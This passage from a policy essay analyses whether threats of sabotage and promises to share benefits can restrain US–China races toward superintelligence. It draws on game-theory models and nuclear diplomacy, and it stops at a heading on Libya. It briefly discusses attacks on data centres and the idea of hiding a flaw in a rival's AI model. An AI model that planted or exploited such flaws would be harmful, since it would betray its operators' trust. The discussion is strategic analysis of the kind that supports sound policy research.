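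A slower approach causes a different problem, which Wildeford and Delaney call "salami slicing" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state takes many small steps, none of them big enough to justify a response. Suppose that attacking an American project would do China 20 units of harm, and that each American step towards automated research does 3 units of harm to China's security. No single step is worth an attack, but ten steps do 30 units of harm. A far-sighted government would count all ten at the first step, but it couldn't be sure that the other nine would follow.

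AI companies now report that, by their own measures, AI leads a rising share of their research under human supervision. That share could rise much further without making the research "fully autonomous". If AI did half the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast. A project could therefore reach the tenfold speed-up that worries Hendrycks and colleagues while people still did a tenth of the work, and its government could truthfully say that it had not crossed the line into fully autonomous research.

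Real projects would probably speed up less, because experiments need computing time as well as labour. But "fully autonomous" is a poor threshold if rivals take it literally. A limit on how much research AI may lead, or on how fast a project may advance, would fit the danger better. Rivals would first have to agree on how to measure these things, which at present the companies measure themselves. MIRI quotes a more concrete example from Hendrycks, "a fleet of thousands of AIs" doing fully automated research. Spies could at least look for a fleet of that size.

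Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney notes that NATO countries have no clear rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but that Russia would probably send more aircraft if it knew they would never shoot one down. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They expect rivals to clear up the remaining ambiguity in regular talks or, if talks fail, through early and limited sabotage.

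These examples make it plausible that a vague threat could deter a sudden, obvious recursion, but they give less reason to think it could deter a gradual one. A state gives up little by leaving its rival's power grid alone. Each advance in AI research, however, may bring it profits and military advantages, so it has a constant incentive to test how far it can go without provoking sabotage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr is less worried about missing a red line. He expects superintelligence to emerge in small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment lets one state dominate the rest. This is reassuring only if the steps come slowly enough for rivals to keep up.

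### What rivals could see

Even developers have trouble knowing how close they are to a red line. MIRI points out that a company that trains a model to write better code may also make it better at AI research, whether or not it intends to. The company can't reliably predict the model's abilities in advance, and can extend them after training by giving the model better tools. A foreign government has to judge this from outside. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state might conceal a project by spreading it over many sites or putting it underground. AI Frontiers argues that rivals would find it harder to observe progress than "Superintelligence Strategy" acknowledges.

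Inspections would help, but MIRI considers the plan for getting them to be circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept inspections, yet rivals may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Rivals could instead threaten something easier to identify, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the state lets inspectors in. MIRI says this seems unprecedented and needs more research.

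Hendrycks and Khoja's plan to start with espionage and add verification later works only if spies can find the most dangerous projects now. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such projects are probably highly visible at present, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Even after finding the data centre, a rival would probably need a source in the company or access to its computers to learn whether the AI inside is serving customers or designing its successor.

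### Whether the sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found leading American data centres vulnerable to relatively cheap sabotage.

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference, and they could return to a copy saved before the attack. Malicious software that destroys hardware, as Stuxnet did, would have to work on different kinds of chips held by different companies, and an operator who spotted it could turn off the power. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI mentions, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects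 in secret. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. MIRI admits that this is limited evidence.

Physical attacks can do more lasting damage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. The attacks cut power and triggered fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. An attacker can also shut down a large computing cluster by disabling its cooling or transformers, without touching the chips. Brookings warns that even expensive defences, such as underground construction and anti-drone jamming, may not withstand sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones.

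But Iran was attacking sites in its own region, while China and the United States would have to strike each other across the Pacific. Mazarr argues, as he did in an earlier essay with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Even a successful strike may not set a project back for long if the state running it keeps adding chips. Suppose a state's stock of AI chips doubles every year, and a strike destroys 90 percent of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the state recovers its old stock in about 11 months. It reaches eight times its old stock only two months later than it would have without the strike. The attacker could cause a much longer delay by also destroying the chip factories, but it would have to attack more targets, perhaps in other countries.

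AI that is good at hacking could help an attacker find weaknesses in a data centre's software, or help the owner find and repair them first. The leading state would probably have better AI for both jobs, so a trailing state might lose its ability to sabotage the leader just when it was most afraid. Mazarr and his colleagues go further and argue that if a state reached superintelligence before an attack, it could prevent the attack altogether.

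Some forms of sabotage don't require destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could hide a flaw in an American model, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust the model with military work. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model also counts as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the rivals.

States can also prepare for an attack. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, and to exchange formal pledges with China not to attack each other's AI programmes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making American AI more resilient. If the United States took this advice, threats of sabotage would deter it less.

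### Whether a rival would dare

A state that could sabotage its rival's project might still not do so for fear of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore risk nuclear war even by hacking an American project, and would probably take a greater risk by firing missiles at it. Its leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Current norms also discourage an attack, because governments treat training an AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable.

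Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once security officials understand what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so sabotaging it is self-defence. They also note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even when much less is at stake.

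The argument about routine cyber operations is more convincing for cyberattacks than for missiles. An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose that American domination and a war would each be a loss of 100 for China. A cyberattack reduces the risk of domination by a third but carries a 5 percent risk of war. Missile strikes reduce the risk of domination by five-sixths but carry a 40 percent risk of war. The table shows China's total expected loss from domination and war.

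| Chance of American domination if China does nothing | Loss if China does nothing | Loss after a cyberattack | Loss after missile strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| 60% | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 65 | 55 |

If China puts the danger at 30 percent, it would launch a cyberattack but not missiles. Missiles become its best option only if it puts the danger above 70 percent. A moderately worried China could therefore credibly threaten to slow an American project, but not to stop it.

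China does not seem very worried yet. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect to face a great strategic disadvantage soon. They see the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. MIRI asked in 2025 why, apart from export controls, states were not already threatening or sabotaging one another's AI programmes. One possible answer is that states have low expectations of superintelligence.

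The United States also has to recognise a serious threat when China makes one. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" with little follow-through, so Washington might wrongly assume that China was bluffing. China could show that the threat was real by working up the escalation ladder.

### Whether the threatened loss is large enough

Rehman and colleagues raise another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI programme whether it halts the programme itself or rivals destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it essentially no extra reason to halt.

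To see how much this matters, let R be the value of racing if nobody interferes, and H the value of holding back. Sabotage leaves the state with H − c, where c is the extra cost of having tried and failed. If s is the chance that rivals successfully sabotage the project, racing is worth (1 − s)R + s(H − c). The threat deters if this is no more than H, which means

s ≥ (R − H) / (R − H + c)

In the earlier example of a trailing state, racing was worth 35 and holding back was worth 10. The table shows how likely successful sabotage must be for the threat to deter that state.

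| Extra cost of a sabotaged project, c | Chance of successful sabotage needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 15 | 62.5% |
| 25 | 50% |
| 75 | 25% |

If Rehman and colleagues are right that stopping costs as much as being stopped, c is zero and only certain sabotage deters.

c is probably above zero. A state that stops voluntarily keeps its chips and staff and can use them for medicine or business, but it loses those uses if missiles destroy its data centres. If a cyberattack only spoils a training run, the state may lose little beyond the project itself. At c = 2, the attack would have to be about 93 percent certain to succeed to deter the state. Cyberattacks may therefore deter least, even if they are the kind of sabotage a rival is most willing to carry out.

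Sabotage deters even less if it only delays the project. Suppose the state rebuilds and returns to the race, which is now worth 25 to it instead of 35 because of the delay. If it also lost 15 in the attack, it ends up with 10, the same as if it had held back. Sabotage would then have to be certain just to make the state indifferent between racing and holding back.

MIRI concludes that rivals would probably need to threaten wider punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In the table, if c is raised to 75, even a 25 percent chance of carrying out the threat is enough to deter. But such attacks are far more likely to lead to war, so the threat is harder to believe.

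The formula also assumes that leaders weigh costs and benefits calmly. MIRI notes that many leaders dislike risk and might hold back even when the expected value favours racing, because they fear losing a huge investment or provoking a wider conflict. Others might take unusual risks for fear of coming second. If private companies do the work, a government might let them continue, since stopping them could ruin its own chance of winning. MIRI also doubts that either the United States or China is content with the current balance of power.

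Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives the strategy about a 25 percent chance of working. These are one researcher's judgements, but raising each of them to 80 percent would still give only a 51 percent chance.

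### What the threat might still achieve

As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a threat aimed mainly at a recursion could push a state towards slower development, with people still in charge of the research. If slower development is worth 25 to the state and the extra cost of sabotage, c, is 15, the chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the state falls from 62.5 percent to 40 percent. This is a good reply to Rehman and colleagues, though it does not help if c is zero. Rivals must also be able to tell slow development from a recursion, which brings back the problem of the gradual red line.

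A delay can also help the rival, even if the threat of it doesn't deter the state that suffers it. If Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, as recent estimates suggest, an attack that stopped American progress for six months could remove most of the lead. The United States would then have reason to attack China's project in return. Both projects might continue more slowly, as in the exercises that MIRI describes. That would leave more time for safety research and negotiation, if the attacks did not escalate.

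Sabotage is less useful for learning what a state wants. Hendrycks and Khoja would take it as a sign that a state seeks dominance if it kept strengthening its defenses after repeated attacks, but a state that only feared attack might do the same.

### Drawing the line at chips and data centres

MIRI proposes much earlier red lines, such as manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of computing power in data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than research methods, and rivals would have more time to respond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with members willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

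Drawing the line earlier could make a threat of sabotage more effective if violations are easier to detect, even though states would have to give up more. Suppose rivals have a 60 percent chance of detecting a recursion in time and an 80 percent chance of stopping one they detect. Sabotage then succeeds 48 percent of the time, which is below the 62.5 percent needed to deter when c is 15. If they instead draw the line at large data centres and detect 95 percent of violations, with the same chance of stopping those they detect, the success rate rises to 76 percent. States without large data centres would lose some of the ordinary benefits of AI, so holding back might be worth only 5 instead of 10. That raises the success rate needed to about 67 percent, but the threat still deters.

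Hendrycks and Khoja are open to drawing lines earlier if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. They expect states to need inspections and other transparency measures first, backed by the threat of sabotage. Barnett and Scher of MIRI prefer an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. They rate the risk of war as high if states rely on threats of sabotage and low under an agreed halt, though they admit a halt would be difficult to achieve.

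The main weakness of an earlier red line is that a rival may be unwilling to enforce it. The rival would have to threaten attacks before anyone had built a dangerous system, over chips and data centres that might otherwise serve hospitals and banks. Governments would probably find that threat hardest to carry out while superintelligence still seems far away.

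## Rewards and punishments in formal models of technology races

The calculations so far have mostly considered one state's decision while treating its rival's behavior as fixed. In game theory, each side chooses with the other's choices in mind. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Several models of technology races include something like a promised share or a penalty for racing, but their assumptions differ considerably.

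### Paying a laggard in technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a trailing state gives up one technology and the leader shares others. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

The players are two states, one of which is a few discoveries ahead. In each period, both decide whether to do research, which costs money. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Whoever is ahead then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. A discovery yields a benefit in every later period, which the states split if both have the discovery. Otherwise, the state that has it gets the whole benefit. At an unpredictable point, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI and the race ends. From then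 on, the winner collects a prize in each period and the loser suffers a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. If either state breaks the bargain, both race from then on.

No outside authority has to enforce this. If the laggard cheated, it would lose the growing stock of tested technology that the leader gives it, and it would lose the protection from accidents that comes from having only one state experimenting. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard's threat to resume racing is as serious after ten discoveries as it was after one, since the gap between the two never widens.

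In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind, which they call the "Goldilocks effect". Each period, a discovery is worth 0.9, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it is worth −4. Sharing a discovery halves the leader's benefit from it to 0.45, whereas losing the race instead of winning it would leave the leader 5 worse off per period. If the laggard is only one discovery behind, its chance of winning is too good to give up. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather stop sharing.

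If the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the bargain fails whatever the gap. The laggard would willingly leave the race, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to offer a share in return. High stakes can therefore make this bargain easier, because they give the leader more reason to share. If ordinary discoveries have low value, a distant laggard drops out without being promised a share, and if they have very high value, both states keep researching regardless of the gap.

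Stafford and Trager also let the leader pay the laggard in money instead of technology. Sometimes only money can keep the laggard from racing, but it can also fail where sharing technology would succeed. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it will stop paying, so the laggard plans to resume racing just before then. The leader foresees this and plans to stop paying sooner, and the deal unravels back to the first payment. Deals unravel this way mainly when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off.

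The bargain can hold despite some secrecy. Even if the leader can't detect secret research, the laggard may choose not to do any when transformative AI is distant or accidents would do great damage. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals. But a leader that has nothing new to share because of bad luck will appear to be cheating, which could end the bargain.

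This is the best formal support for paying during the race instead of afterwards. But the laggard still suffers the full harm of losing once transformative AI arrives, so a state that expected conquest would accept payment only if its chances of winning were already poor. The gap is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many discoveries a lead of six or seven months represents. In the example, a gap of two discoveries is very different from a gap of three.

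### Speeding up the careful or slowing down the reckless

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments. In its model, AI developers meet in pairs, and each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, s. Developers earn money along the way, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. An unsafe winner has a probability p of losing everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better, so the model tracks which strategies spread.

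Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. When the prize is large, safety is better for the group if s(1 − p) is below 1. But an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize from any safe one it meets. Over one race against a safe opponent and one against an unsafe opponent, it earns 3s(1 − p) times as much in total as a safe developer would, so safety spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for the group once p exceeds 33 percent but spreads only once p exceeds 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, developers drift into unsafe work although they would all do better if they were all safe.

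Han and colleagues then add safe developers who give up some of their own speed to punish or reward opponents. A punisher slows down an opponent that worked unsafely, and a rewarder speeds up one that worked safely.

When the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, punishment usually reduces unsafe work at least as much as reward does. Punishment can help even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. If it brings both to a halt, punishers have the advantage over unsafe developers throughout that range. A reward helps only if it adds more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the rewarder's. For example, a reward that adds 1 and takes 0.5 lowers the level of risk at which rewarders gain the advantage from 78 to 67 percent, and one that adds 3 and takes 1.5 lowers it to 44 percent. Rewards reduce unsafe work more than punishment does only when, as in the second example, they slow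 the rewarder a lot but speed up the recipient even more.

Rewarders also have trouble surviving, because safe developers who accept rewards and never give any do better. The problem with punishment is different. When the risk is below 33 percent, everyone gains from fast development, but effective punishment still suppresses it. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is and punishment when the danger is clearly high.

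That advice is sensible for a regulator, but it is hard to apply to sabotage between nuclear powers. The sanctions considered include reporting misconduct and refusing to collaborate. In the model, a punished developer never retaliates, and a disaster ruins only the reckless winner, whereas an out-of-control superintelligence could endanger every state. The reward also differs from a benefit-sharing assurance because it speeds up a careful developer, while the assurance rewards a trailing state for staying behind.

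Even without rewards or punishments, a player's best choice in this kind of game can depend on what it expects the other player to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a similar race and calculates when neither of two players with fixed strategies would gain by switching. If the maximum risk from unsafe work is between about 52 and 92 percent, each player does best by matching the other, so it is stable for both to work safely or for both to work unsafely.

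### Making it less bad to lose

"Racing to the Precipice", a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival.

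In a version with two teams, the risk of disaster rises with enmity (e). Suppose everyone knows that one team is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where giving up all safety moves a team forward by 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − 0.3. Overtaking is then worth about s − 0.3 to the laggard, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard overtakes if s is greater than 0.3/e, so that is the highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead. With complete enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. At e = 0.5 the risk is 40 percent, and at e = 0.3 it is zero.

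A promised share has a similar effect to lower enmity (e) because it makes losing less bad, even if the teams remain just as hostile to each other. If the loser is certain to get a share worth half the prize, e falls from 1 to 0.5, leaving aside what the winner gives up. If the loser sees only a 60 percent chance of getting that share, e falls to 0.7 and the risk of disaster is still 57 percent.

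Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, describe two countries that each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the added danger when AGI arrives. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, which is less than half. Accelerating against a cautious rival is therefore worth

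(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is negative, they are in a coordination game, like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Benefit-sharing would raise B and lower A. Suppose A = 100, B = 10, x = 0.3 and c = 15. Accelerating is worth 18 − 15 = 3, so both countries race. If the winner has to give the loser 20, then A is 80 and B is 30, and accelerating is worth 10 − 15 = −5. The payment counts twice because it makes winning less attractive and losing more bearable. But if each country privately intends not to pay, A stays at 100. Each will then hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other would pay is above 75 percent and expects the other to hold back too.

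Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn smaller returns until it does. With the original numbers and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, countries can sustain restraint if it earns them 0.33 more than acceleration in each round without AGI. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn 3 more. Modest payments might therefore keep states from racing while AGI is far away, but the payments would have to grow as AGI came closer.

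### When danger stops a race

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough c turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. It models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, so a credible promise to share the benefits would lower it.

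If its rival pauses, a state will pause too as long as

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

where r is the rival's chance of winning when both pause, and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. One of their cases sets σ at 0.1, which simplifies the condition to about C ≥ 5.2Wr − 1. The table uses it to show how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the value of a safe win, before each state will join a pause.

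| State | W = 1 (loser gets nothing) | W = 0.7 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either state in an even race | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

The laggard is the hardest to stop because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Suppose both states set C at 2 and the loser gets nothing. The frontrunner then fears catastrophe enough to pause even if the laggard races, so the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". If a promised share cuts W to 0.5, the laggard pauses as well.

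Stafford and Trager find that distant laggards are easier to satisfy, largely because racing is expensive. In their model, the laggard has to pay for research every period, with little hope of winning. In the moratorium model, the laggard spends nothing to race. The only downside of racing is the risk of catastrophe, and the laggard faces that risk from its own AI only if it wins. A trailing state that already spends heavily on AI for other reasons may be closer to the moratorium model.

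The moratorium model optimistically assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe and that one of the two states still goes on to win. States would find a moratorium less attractive if they expected it to last forever or to leave AI somewhat dangerous when it ended.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker conclusion. Two states are deciding whether to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe, whoever deployed it. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. If S is the loser's share of the prize, the rush to deploy begins once V reaches

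I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This formula does not include the size of the catastrophe. States may rush to deploy even when each expects to be worse off than if none had rushed, a situation Tan calls the "suicide region".

This follows from Tan's assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway. In the models by Abraham et al. and Roussel et al., two cautious states can avoid the danger together, so a greater danger gives them more reason to be cautious. Tan's assumption fits the last days of a race between states that no longer expect restraint from each other, but it fits less well while they can still see and respond to each other's restraint.

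Sharing helps even in Tan's model. If I is 10 and π is 0.5, states rush once AGI is worth 20. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises that threshold to 40, and giving it half removes the advantage of going first. Tan also suggests making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for it. A penalty of 10 that falls only on the state that deploys would also raise the threshold to 40, because it doesn't cancel out as a shared catastrophe does. The threat of sabotage likewise falls only on the state that races, although rivals would have to act before deployment.

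### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams with complete enmity each have an ability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If neither knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both abilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages one third, so the average risk is 67 percent. When the race is close, each team knows that giving up slightly more safety will put it in front. Stafford and Trager doubt that this applies to AI, because nobody knows exactly what it takes to win and a little more effort doesn't guarantee victory.

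The teams in that model also choose only once, so they can't use information to respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop for good, and suggest that the model may also apply to states. The risk of a disaster that ruins both firms depends on how far the more advanced one has gone.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each trusts the other to be rational, the race can't go past a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and, with nobody left to race, will prefer to stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the rival may not respond in time, and both may keep going until disaster. If trust is low enough, they race to disaster in every equilibrium, because each thinks the other is probably a fanatic who will never stop. At moderate trust, learning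 of a stop sooner can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a related temptation: racing in secret. In the paper, firms see each other's AI models only at deployment, some time after development. Two firms can agree to go slowly only if neither would gain by secretly racing during that delay.

Inspections are therefore most useful for confirming quickly that a rival has stopped. Telling two hostile states exactly how close they are is riskier, at least when a small extra effort could decide the race.

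### Sabotage, default and attack

Four of the models (Armstrong et al., Abraham et al., Roussel et al., and Tan) support the idea that competitors are less tempted to race when losing is less bad for them. Stafford and Trager agree that a leader can buy restraint, but in their model the leader pays only because it fears losing.

The models are less useful for analyzing sabotage. Stafford and Trager leave it for future work, and both Hendrycks and colleagues and Barnett and Scher describe a regime of threatened sabotage without modeling it formally. The sanctions in the model by Han and colleagues come closest, but that model leaves out retaliation. One could add sabotage to the RAND model by raising x, the cautious country's chance of coming first. If the threat of sabotage raised x from 0.3 to 0.4 in the original example, accelerating would be worth 9 − 15 = −6 instead of 3. But the model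 would also have to include the harm from a war that sabotage might start.

None of these models lets a state attack its rival before the race ends, and adding that option could change the result. In the RAND example with a payment of 20, mutual restraint is worth 55 to each country and a mutual race is worth 40. If attacking were worth 45, a country that trusted its rival would still hold back, but one that expected a race would prefer to attack, so a breakdown of trust would lead to war instead of a race.

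The models also leave out the possibility that the winner defaults on a promised share. In most of them, the loser's payoff is a number that the winner has no chance to withhold. Stafford and Trager let the leader stop sharing during the race, but neither state can do anything after transformative AI arrives. Models in which the winner takes everything assume that the winner will pay, even though fear of that outcome is what makes a leader's promises hard to believe.

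## What nuclear diplomacy shows about promises and preventive attacks

Nuclear history includes broken promises and preventive attacks, which formal models mostly leave out. Governments have offered countries reactors, oil and trade to keep them from building nuclear weapons, and have also hacked and bombed nuclear facilities. Both sides of the AI debate draw on this record. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace echoes Atoms for Peace, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage.

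### Reactors in return for restraint

President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, seven years after the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan. Under the program, the United States would help other countries with reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, would check that they did.

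The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The treaty also commits the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

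Much of the promised help arrived, and about thirty countries now have nuclear power stations. But Article IV doesn't oblige anyone to sell a particular technology, and suppliers became more cautious after India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974. The device's plutonium came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

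Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that India's path is unusual. It is harder to show that sharing civilian technology stopped any state from building a bomb, since many treaty members never wanted one and others relied on American protection.

The timing of the benefits probably helped the bargain last. A country with reactors needs fuel and parts for decades, and its suppliers want it to stay without nuclear weapons for just as long, so neither side reaches a point where it has received everything it wanted and can safely break the deal. A scheme to share the benefits of AI could work the same way only while the leader still cared whether the other state raced.

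### The reactors North Korea never got

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but in 1993 it threatened to leave after inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme, let inspectors monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle the facilities. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and the two governments agreed to move towards normal relations.

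The plutonium freeze held for eight years. The oil often came late, and the reactors fell so far behind schedule that builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly seeking equipment to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. After American officials confronted it in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006.

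Both sides had kept the parts of the deal that were easiest to check. Inspectors could see that the reactor was shut down, and North Korea could count the oil. The most valuable benefit was due last, so North Korea had to wait years to learn whether it would arrive. Some American officials expected the regime to collapse before then, which gave Washington little reason to hurry. A state that expects to be far ahead in AI by the time it must deliver the largest benefit it promised would have a similar reason to delay.

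Secrecy also contributed a lot to the deal's failure. North Korea could stop the work that inspectors were watching and continue elsewhere, much as a state could accept payments and keep developing AI in a hidden data centre. Eight years without new plutonium was a considerable achievement, but it only slowed the programme as a whole.

### Why states defy believable threats

North Korea also had reason to wonder whether giving up its weapons would make it safe. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that scholars and governments pay too little attention to assurance, the implied promise that a coercer will spare a state that complies. A threat works only if its target expects to be punished for defying it and spared for complying.

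The "assurance dilemma" is that making a threat more believable tends to make the assurance less believable. A fleet off the coast shows that a government is prepared to attack, but it may also suggest that the government has already decided to. This may help explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. Pauly cites estimates that American threats have succeeded 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. US security strategies published since 1987 contain, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

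A state that complies may be punished anyway if the coercer has other demands. In the 1980s South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear programme because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue. Another country may also attack, whatever the coercer has promised. And a state that admits to secret work may reveal something its enemies didn't know and provoke further threats. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but admitted only what it thought its enemies already knew. As sanctions continued, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

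A coercer can address each of these fears. It can separate its demands, so that a state that meets one escapes part of the punishment. It can restrain allies and domestic opponents who might wreck the deal. It can also show the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target loses less by confessing.

Pauly counts at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and studies four targets in detail: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. The sources include government archives, interviews and tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In these cases, concessions followed stronger assurances more closely than stronger threats. Four cases are too few to establish how often this happens, but they provide unusually direct evidence of what the targets feared.

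Rewards can matter too. *Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta, 2020) examines countries that began working towards a bomb but stopped before building one. It argues that states are most likely to turn back when others threaten sanctions and offer rewards that help leaders save face at home, particularly if military force remains an option. On this account, benefits work best as part of a negotiation under pressure, and need not end a weapons programme on their own.

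### Libya's bargain

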